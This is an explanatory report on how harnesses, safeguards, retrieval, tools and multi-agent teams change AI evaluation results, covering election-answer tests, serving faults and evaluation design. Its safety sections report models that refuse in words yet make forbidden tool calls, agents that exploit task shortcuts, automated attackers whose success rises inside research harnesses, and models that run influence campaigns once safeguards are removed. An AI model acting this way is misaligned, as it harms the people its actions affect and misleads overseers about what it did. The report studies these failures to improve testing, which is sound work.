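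The same announcement also reports a test of whether Claude declined 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and complied with 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. These scores do not necessarily conflict with the October results, because an answer can comply with a legitimate request and still contain last year's deadline.

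In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through their developer interfaces. They rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to VOA. Meta's Llama 2, for example, told them that Californians could vote by text message (Washington Examiner, *Popular chatbots generating false election information could mislead voters*). Meta called the findings "meaningless" (Associated Press, 2024) and said that its public product, Meta AI, would have answered the same prompts more accurately. The organisers conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that developer and public interfaces don't always give the same answers, but pointed out that chatbots and other AI services are built on developer interfaces.

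Both sides were partly right in 2024. Testing the model through the API can't show what voters see in Meta AI. The results still matter to anyone building a voter-information service on the same model, because that service won't have equivalents of Meta's additions unless its developer builds them.

### What would settle the dispute

The testers' reply is the right kind of evidence because results from the web interface are directly relevant to what the public gets. Its strength depends on the numbers behind "comparable".

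Suppose testers put 200 questions to Claude through each interface and get 66 wrong answers through the API and 62 on the website, a gap of two percentage points. If they treat the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the 95% interval runs from 7 points in the API's favour to 11 points in the website's. The results would look comparable, yet they are consistent with the website's safeguards preventing up to a third of the errors.

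Because both interfaces received the same questions, the testers can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing the two answers to each question. Suppose 54 questions got a wrong answer through both interfaces, 12 only through the API and 8 only on the website. The gap is still two points, but the interval shrinks to a range from 2 points in the API's favour to 6 in the website's. The testers could also read the answers to the 20 questions where the results differed and check whether a search or a banner caused the difference.

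In a fair comparison, testers would send each question through both interfaces several times on the same day, each time in a new conversation. They would record the model, the search setting, the location given to the product, the sources it opened and everything on the screen. Graders would mark the text without knowing which interface it came from, and separately judge whether the whole screen, including the banner, would mislead a voter.

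The name "Claude" covers several models, so it doesn't identify which one was tested. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) was more specific. It tested six developers' default consumer models, the ones people get if they don't change any settings.

Even a clear gap between the interfaces wouldn't show which safeguard caused it. Anthropic could find out by switching off the system prompt, the banner and search one at a time. Outsiders can only approximate this, by adding a search tool and the published prompt to their API requests.

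Another study, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI under several platform conditions. In every condition, the products were inconsistent about directing voters to their state's official election website, which suggests that poor voting information isn't confined to one way of using a product. The finding can't settle Anthropic's case, because it concerns referrals rather than accuracy and neither product is Claude.

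The October figures also went out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October 20 the company had connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. ChatGPT could then draw on registration rules, deadlines and voting locations directly, which could correct its answers in a way that a banner linking elsewhere could not. Its error rate of a tenth may largely describe the product before that date. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers too.

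### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the voting dispute, nobody outside Anthropic could be sure which parts differed between the two interfaces. Anthropic also sells a model in two forms and openly describes how they differ. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mythos may still have some safeguards, since Anthropic described the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having "different levels" of them.

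A result for one form can reveal a lot or almost nothing about the other, depending on whether a safeguard intervened. The table gives invented results for tests that used the same tools and settings.

| Result | What it shows about the other form |
| --- | --- |
| Fable fixes 70% of a set of software bugs, and no safeguard fires | Mythos should score about the same |
| Fable fails a biology task after a safeguard fires | Almost nothing about whether Mythos can do the task |
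| Fable completes a dangerous task | Mythos can very probably do it too |
| Mythos completes a dangerous task | Fable's model has the ability, but its safeguards may or may not block the request |
| Mythos fails a dangerous task despite thorough attempts | Fable probably can't do it either |
| Mythos answers a harmless biology question well | Fable may still pass the question to a weaker model |

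The last row describes a drawback of safeguards that only a test of Fable can measure. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on an earlier version, Fable 5, and reported that the system switched to a less capable model about 85% less often on biology queries. Such a change can raise a benchmark score considerably.

For example, suppose that the main model answers 90% of a set of biology questions correctly, the weaker model answers 60%, and the safeguards send 30% of the questions to the weaker one. If those questions are no harder than the rest, the product scores

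0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 81%

If the switches are cut by 85%, the weaker model answers 4.5% of the questions, and the score rises to almost 89%. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the model had learned some biology, although its weights hadn't changed.

Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model could do if the safeguards failed. In its April announcement, Anthropic describes a test of whether models could plan and run a political influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. A tester who saw only the refusals couldn't have known whether the models were able to run such a campaign.

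The protected system refused nearly all of those particular requests, but it might not if someone reworded them a hundred times. The result without safeguards shows how much depends on them, but overstates what an ordinary user could get. A company deciding whether to release a model needs both results, plus a test in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards.

It isn't always clear what turning safeguards "off" means. A model trained to refuse keeps that tendency after testers disconnect the classifiers around it. Anthropic attributes the refusals to safeguards and training together, so its statement doesn't show how much each contributed. Testers who turn safeguards off should report what they removed and whether they used a version of the model with less refusal training.

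A safeguard can also work inside the model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the hidden limits that Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5's help with AI development could work by rewriting the user's prompt or applying steering vectors. A steering vector adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Two products with "the same underlying model" could then perform differently even if that model wrote every answer. The visible version that replaced the hidden limits switches to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and according to Anthropic's revised system card, it no longer differs in kind from Fable's other safeguards.

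### Faults in serving the model

Anthropic announced its change to the biology safeguards, but other changes are accidental, and the company may take weeks to notice them. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in the infrastructure that runs its models.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault disrupted the choice of tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in replies to English prompts. The third came from a bug in the software that compiles the model's calculations for Google's chips, and sometimes removed the most probable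 next token from consideration.

Users complained, but their reports were confusing because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An evaluation that scores only the final answer counts a run as a success even if Claude made a mistake and recovered along the way.

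These faults arose in running the model, so they could affect developers' API requests as well as Anthropic's own apps. The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 came from changes in the product and did not affect the API. Outsiders who regularly tested the API might have caught the 2025 faults but would have missed the 2026 ones. To catch both, they would have to run the same tasks through the API and the product.

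### Repeating the questions

A tester can detect a change by asking the same questions again later. A single answer to each is rarely enough, because chatbots vary their answers. If a chatbot gives one registration date in 80% of conversations and another in 20%, two conversations on the same day will produce different dates 32% of the time. The tester therefore needs to ask each question several times in each round and compare how often each answer occurs.

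*Model Equality Testing* (2024) sets out a method that needs only the text of the replies. The tester collects several replies to each of a fixed set of prompts, and later does the same again. Next, the tester scores the similarity of every pair of replies to the same prompt, and calculates

difference = average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new

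If nothing has changed, old replies resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, so the difference between the two similarities is close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester pools all the replies, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this thousands of times. A real difference should be larger than almost all of those from the random splits.

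In the registration date example, two replies count as similar (1) if they give the same date and dissimilar (0) if they don't. In September, 40 of 50 replies give the first date and 10 give the second. In October the split is 28 to 22. The average similarity is 0.68 within September, 0.51 within October and 0.54 between the months, so the difference is about 0.12. Randomly shuffling the replies between the months produces a difference at least that large only about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence of a change. But a tester who checks 100 such questions separately should expect about two results like this by chance, and needs either a stricter threshold or one test for the whole set.

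The 2024 experiments compared full replies using a simple measure of how much two strings overlap. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected a deliberate change to a model 77% of the time. The researchers then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found 11 that gave a different distribution of replies than the weights Meta had released.

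Testers can run Llama's released weights themselves and use the output as a reference. They can't do this with a closed product unless they work for the company, so outside testers' only reference is an earlier sample from the same product. If the product was already faulty when they first sampled it, the reference will include the fault and the test won't detect it.

The method also misses rare faults. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would affect about two replies in a sample of 250, too few to stand out. At the 16% rate reached in the worst hour in August 2025, it would affect about 40. Even then a tester could have missed it, because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones, so some accounts got many bad replies and others got none. Testers would do better to spread their requests over several accounts and times of day.

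A difference in distribution doesn't show whether the product got better or worse, or why. Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities, but this method also works on apps that don't return them.

Election questions are also difficult to test with because the right answers can change. For example, a chatbot should answer "Can I still register?" differently after the deadline. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) gave models a fixed survey throughout the campaign. This kept the comparisons clean, but the researchers couldn't adapt the questions to new events or follow up on odd replies. A tester could include some questions whose answers don't depend on the date, such as how many senators a state has. If a chatbot's answers to those also change, the news is unlikely to be the reason.

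The products' sources changed in this way during the voting-information test. Gardner reports that social media supplied 6% of citations over the whole period and campaign websites 4.6%. In October, however, the products cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. Citations of Instagram fell most. The AI companies may have changed which sources they search, or the social platforms may have restricted access. The citation counts can't distinguish these explanations. A breakdown by product and day would help, because a change made by one company should appear only in its own product.

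A single test just before an election would have missed the shift. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand and have a say in how AI systems affect politics.

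## Safety behaviour when a model is given documents, tools or teammates

A company can build an agent on a model that another company trained and tested. It will probably rely on the developer's evidence that the model refuses harmful requests, and most tests of that kind look only at what a model writes. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that found none scoring a model's written refusals together with its tool calls. To conclude from a chat test that the agent is safe too, the company needs three premises:

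1. The model refuses harmful requests in chat.
2. The pipeline presents the same request in a form that the model treats in the same way.
3. Nothing else in the pipeline changes what happens to the request.

A model's refusal rate depends on which requests the tester chooses and how hard the tester tries to get a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the harmful chat requests used by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, but only 58% of those used by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Tool Specifications Matter*. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to GPT-5.2. It gave harmful answers to 2% of them when asked directly and 56% when a persistent automated attacker asked.

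### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the source is Wikipedia. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets. Each model answered every question first without documents and then with the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs, and another model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with the documents.

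Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained harmful material that answered the question, so harmful documents can't explain most of the change. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
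| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

In some unsafe answers, the model put harmless material to harmful use, such as using a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting it. In others, it added dangerous details from its own memory, although its instructions were to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources is too unlike the requests used in refusal training to trigger a refusal. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the instruction to use them, because the model received both together.

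Gemma's low score is misleading. The model refused 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably failing at the task more than declining to do harm.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer, in percent.

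| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A separate panel of three judge models rated whether the answers were harmful, and the results were similar. Documents containing the answer increased harmful answers the most. With documents that were only on the topic, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. In one case, Qwen first wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory.

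These results weaken the 2025 claim about harmless documents but don't overturn it. The 2026 test used different models and prompts, and all its answers came from Wikipedia. An and colleagues also counted a paragraph as harmful only if two judge models both classified it that way, so some of their "harmless" paragraphs may have contained a usable answer.

The model behaved most safely when given random documents, but often because it replied that it couldn't find the information. It may stop refusing for that reason once the search finds a better page. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* had reported in 2025 that the loss of safety was largely independent of how much agents retrieved or how accurately, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference between random and relevant documents.

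*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a stronger effect with real web pages. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average compared with no page. However, four of the eight models tested belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, including the model that was the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench, so the average may not represent other families well. Responses were also more harmful when the models fetched the page with a tool while handling the request than when the harness pasted it in, averaging 2.66 and 2.47 respectively on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

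### The same request with tools in view

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat and tool use in eight open models. They kept the harmful request the same and changed its surroundings one step at a time. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to act |
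| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals. They fell once the model could see the tools, even though its instructions were to reply in words. From plain chat to action, refusals fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 points across the eight models. The scoring method also changed when the tools appeared, from a judge that read the reply to a program that looked for harmful tool calls. The program would miss harm done in words, so the measured drop may be smaller than the real one.

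The researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal activity, both with and without tools. With tools, however, the internal signal of harm had to be much stronger before a model refused.

Pan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the format a harness uses to describe tools. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 58% as a chatbot to 3% as an agent. They measured how well an internal signal linked to refusal separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The signal scored 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with tool descriptions in the usual structured code format. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.89, while keeping the code format but replacing the words with nonsense gave 0.78. Training may have taught models to associate the code format with carrying out instructions.

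The size of the drop can also differ between studies of the same model. Qwen3 8B refused 53.7% of harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark in Rodríguez's tool set-up and 11.3% in Pan's. The harnesses differed, and the scoring may have too.

If models treated both forms of a request alike, requests they refused in chat would almost never lead to a harmful action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models, using 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each. The last column, calculated from the paper's published rates, shows what happened to the requests that each model did not refuse in chat.

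| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Llama was roughly half as likely to make an unsafe tool call when it had refused the chat version of the request. For Qwen, a refusal in chat was almost no guide to what the model would do with tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe. These results are weaker evidence than Rodríguez's on the effect of tools alone, because the tool versions of the requests were also worded differently.

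A model can even refuse in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models of early 2026 access to mock databases and tried to get them to retrieve protected data. Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, models refused in writing but made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in writing. A tester who read only the final replies would have missed all of these calls and counted the runs as safe.

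Tools can make even stronger models refuse fewer harmful requests, though the effect can be modest. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them.

Lee and colleagues tested something like finished products by putting four GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific research. The first column of numbers shows how each harness changed the share of direct requests that got a harmful answer. The other two columns show how often the automated attacker succeeded.

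| Model | Change on direct requests, in points | Attacker's success, model alone | Attacker's success, in the five harnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2 to +18 | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −2 to 0 | 2% | 8% to 30% |

There were only 50 requests, so a change of two percentage points is a single request. The large increases on direct requests came mostly from the DrugAgent harness, while STELLA caused none. GPT-6 Luna kept refusing direct requests in all five harnesses, but every harness made it easier to attack. Nobody has yet run ablations to find out which parts of the harnesses are responsible. None of the judges were chemists, so some of the "harmful" answers may have been wrong.

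### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing a job among several copies of a model creates a different problem, since there may be no copy responsible for the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, for five Claude models. They used two programming tasks and ten consulting briefs, and most of the work involved no openly harmful request.

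In the first programming task, agents build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending a patient home costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents have to choose which goal to miss. The second task is to build a news recommender that should attract views while avoiding misinformation, goals that conflict in the same way.

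In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts for eight programmers. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from a single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

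Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each set-up caught than an ordinary team, averaged over the models, before and after statistical adjustment for those three behaviours.

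| Set-up | Advantage over an ordinary team, in points | Advantage after allowing for the three behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence but not proof, partly because the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for each finding, but the outcome could still have biased what it looked for. On the recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

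Mutual critique didn't reliably help. The researchers tried review by dedicated agents, by fellow programmers and by the manager, and repeated each with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. It may have mattered that a reviewer could send back only one part of the work. The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the complete program and could change any file.

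The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made each agent more cautious, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems. The lead and the document each had uneven results when used alone. Together they brought teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the recommender. Results on the consulting briefs were broadly similar with Opus 4.1, but most of the newer models started with smaller gaps between teams and the single agent on that task. All of the teams used Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

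### Parts that make a pipeline safer than its model

A critique step can also restore refusals that tools have weakened. Pan and colleagues added a call in which the same model first judges whether a request is safe, with the tool descriptions given as plain text. The average refusal rate on harmful tasks across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The format was crucial for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate rose from 5.0% to 72.2% with plain text but only to 6.2% when the tool descriptions in the judging call were in their original format.

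This protection made the agents less accurate on harmless tasks, which the overall average doesn't show. Overall accuracy, measured over equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, rose from 60.9% to 79.6%. If every refusal of a harmful task counts as correct, accuracy on the harmless tasks must have fallen from about 98% to 89%.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports an even larger gain. At first, GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents refused none of the harmful tasks. They refused more than 90% once the harness added a safety-reasoning step and made refusal one of the available actions, and they still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks. Some of the gain may come just from giving the agents an explicit way to refuse.

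A safeguard can also work without changing the model's behaviour. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden calls and remove private data, leaks fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model, but the models attempted the forbidden calls about as often as before. A test of the model alone would not detect that improvement, or the difference between products that share a model but have different safeguards.

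Ordinary retrieval can also make attacks fail. An and colleagues found that most adversarial prompts that worked against Llama 3 8B in chat failed once the pipeline added documents. A chat test would have overstated the danger from those prompts.

### Which way a chat-only result misleads

When the second premise fails, the evaluation usually overestimates safety. Developers train refusals largely on conversations, so models tend to refuse less often when a harmful request comes with tools or an instruction to summarise documents. When the third premise fails, the evaluation can overestimate or underestimate safety. A document that contains the answer makes a refusal less likely, and dividing a task badly can leave no agent checking for harm. However, a well-designed judging step or a block on dangerous actions makes the product safer than its model.

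These protective components only help, though, if someone deliberately includes them. A good chat result is weak evidence that an agent without them is safe, and it is more likely to overstate the agent's safety than to understate it. If a product is heavily protected, a poor chat result may understate its safety.

Chat results are more useful for choosing a model for a document system than for choosing one for an agent. In the 2025 study, the 11 models ranked in mostly the same order with and without documents. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but when given tools, Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls as Llama.

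## What the cases share and how to design an evaluation

In the seven cases, the parts added to a model affected results in six ways, and most cases involved more than one of these effects. The table groups the cases by effect and lists what a test can detect if it scores only the final result.

| What the added part did | Where it happened | What an end-to-end test can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
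| Repaired or spoiled answers | Self-correction; the proof and coding loops | The net change, but not the number of answers that changed in each direction |
| Filtered answers | The checks on olympiad and research proofs | Wrong answers that got through, but not right ones that the filter discarded |
| Optimised a proxy | Essay revision; instructions rewritten to satisfy a judge | The lack of real improvement, if the grader is independent of the loop |
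| Supplied outside information | Web search; documents given to a chatbot | A different score, but not whether the agent found evidence or the answer key |
| Changed the model's situation | Coding harnesses; tools, documents and teammates in safety tests | A change in behaviour, if the test scores actions as well as words |
| Changed over time | Chatbots and coding products after updates or faults | A change, if someone repeats the test through the affected route |

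Most entries in the last column require a second score for comparison, either from the same system without the added part or from an earlier date. The main exception is a wrong answer that gets through a filter, which a good grader can spot in a single run. Even with two scores, an end-to-end test shows only that something changed, and finding the cause takes other methods.

The right design depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models, judge a product or estimate how much someone could get out of a model.

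### Comparing models

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in one harness, with the same tasks, tools, limits and grader. Zhang and colleagues call this a locked-harness protocol and point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. Such a ranking is enough for a company that already has a harness and only wants to choose a model for it.

A broader claim about the models requires a factorial design, which runs every model in every harness. The smallest version that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models and two harnesses, and it keeps constant the task order, computing environment, grading script, API settings and stopping rules. The harnesses have to differ in a way that should affect the results, such as how they shorten a long context. Four combinations can show that the models' ranking reverses from one harness to the other, but two harnesses are too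 few to show how the models would rank in harnesses generally.

Giving every model the same prompt isn't always fair, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but to let the purpose of the test determine how strictly they standardise prompts and settings.

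The choice of a shared harness can also favour one company. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests an open-source harness such as Codex CLI for comparing coding agents. OpenAI makes Codex CLI, and models often do best in their makers' harnesses, so a comparison that used it alone would probably favour OpenAI's models. Adding the other companies' harnesses, or an independent one, would show how much the choice affected the results.

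Equal time limits can also put some harnesses at a disadvantage. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, kept OpenAI's models fixed and replaced Codex with a harness called Terminus-2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide to agent evaluation. The auditors attributed the gap more to the time limit than to ability, because it shrank when agents had more time per task. Running a comparison at two time limits would reveal this problem.

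Spreading tasks over several benchmarks can make a general ranking of models more reliable without increasing the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated that putting all the tasks in one benchmark gives a reliability of about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while spreading the same number over nine benchmarks gives 0.75. They also estimated that a more even allocation of tests on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could have achieved similar reliability for about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000. Spreading tasks helps someone who wants to know which model is better at agentic work in general, but a buyer who needs a model for one job would do better to test that job.

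### Judging a product

An evaluator judging a product should test all of it, through the route its users take. In guidance published in July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to reproduce the product's memory, tools, safeguards and filters, and to isolate the test so that it can't affect live systems. The institute gives an API as an example of how users might reach a system. An API is the right route for testing a service sold to developers but not a public chatbot, as the dispute over election answers showed.

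A product needs repeated tests because agents behave differently from run to run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026), a coding agent had to find and operate published scientific models. The study varied five parts of the agent's configuration over more than 18,000 runs, and about 54% of the variation in outcomes was between runs of the same configuration. With only one run per task, much of that variation would have looked like an effect of the configuration.

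Repeating the test at a later date has a different purpose, which is to detect changes in the product. Even an update that only adds features can make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills or specialist helper agents in stages while leaving the model unchanged. Some leading agents then failed tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop in the benchmark's measure of performance on earlier tasks was 34.7%, when the harness gained more specialist agents. Evaluators should therefore record the date and configuration with each result and repeat the test after any substantial update.

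Evaluations seldom have an agreed pass mark. The Singapore guidance suggests comparing a system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. It also recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fixing the system and retesting it until they no longer occur. But a test without failures doesn't prove that they can't happen. If 300 independent conversations include no payment to the wrong person, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 such conversations a month would pay the wrong person about 100 times a month.

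### Estimating what a model could do

An evaluation that uses a standard harness can underestimate a model's abilities. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve has to try several strong harnesses, improve the prompts and tools, and allow a large budget. This process is called *elicitation*.

The budget can change the result a lot. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends reporting a result like this as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success when someone can make repeated attempts. For example, if an attempt costs $20 and succeeds only 2% of the time, a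 success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford.

Elicitation can also lead to overestimates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent becomes unlikely to finish it. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours.

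Trying many harnesses creates another upward bias. Suppose ten harnesses each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The top score will be about 58% on average, purely by luck. NAAIMES warns that elicitation can overfit in this way. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The report should also state how many harnesses the evaluator tried, how long the work took and how much it cost, because someone with more money or skill might get a higher score.

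### Ablations and component tests

A component test runs one part of the pipeline alone, whereas an ablation reruns the whole pipeline with that part changed. To test a search tool, the evaluator can count how often the right passage appears among the results. To test a critique step, the evaluator can give it some correct drafts and some with known mistakes, then count missed mistakes and false alarms. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends small, fast checks of an agent's observable actions, which developers can run whenever they change a prompt, a tool or the model.

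Component tests take few resources to run and help locate faults, but a part can pass its own test and still be of little use in the pipeline. A search tool may find the right passage, but the model may fail to use it. A critic that catches planted mistakes may miss the ones the drafting model makes, especially if the same model does both the drafting and the critiquing.

An ablation measures what a part contributes in combination with the other parts it was tested with. In Akata's experiments, extra time helped only when the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. An evaluator who tested the time limit with a weak, poorly informed agent would have concluded that time didn't matter.

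It also helps to check that the part does what its name suggests. Akata reports that telling an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it verified its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. If an ablation removed only the instruction and showed no effect, evaluators could wrongly conclude that verification is useless, when the agent had hardly been verifying anything.

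### A refund agent, tested in parts

Suppose the rail company from the first example now lets its assistant issue refunds as well as calculate them. The assistant searches the refund policy, drafts a decision, critiques and revises it, and then issues the refund with a tool. The order matters because a critique after the payment could correct only the message to the customer.

The evaluator writes 200 cases, each with a customer's request, a copy of the booking database and the correct final state of that database. Another model plays the customer. In 60 of the cases, the correct outcome is no refund, because an assistant that refunds everyone would score well on a test made up only of valid claims. Running each case five times gives 1,000 conversations per condition, and the harness resets the database before each one.

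The table shows invented results for six conditions. The score is the percentage of conversations that end with the database in the correct state.

| Condition | Score | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 84% | How often the product would make the right payment decision |
| No critique | 70% | The critique adds 14 points to the full system |
| No policy search | 52% | The search adds 32 points to the full system |
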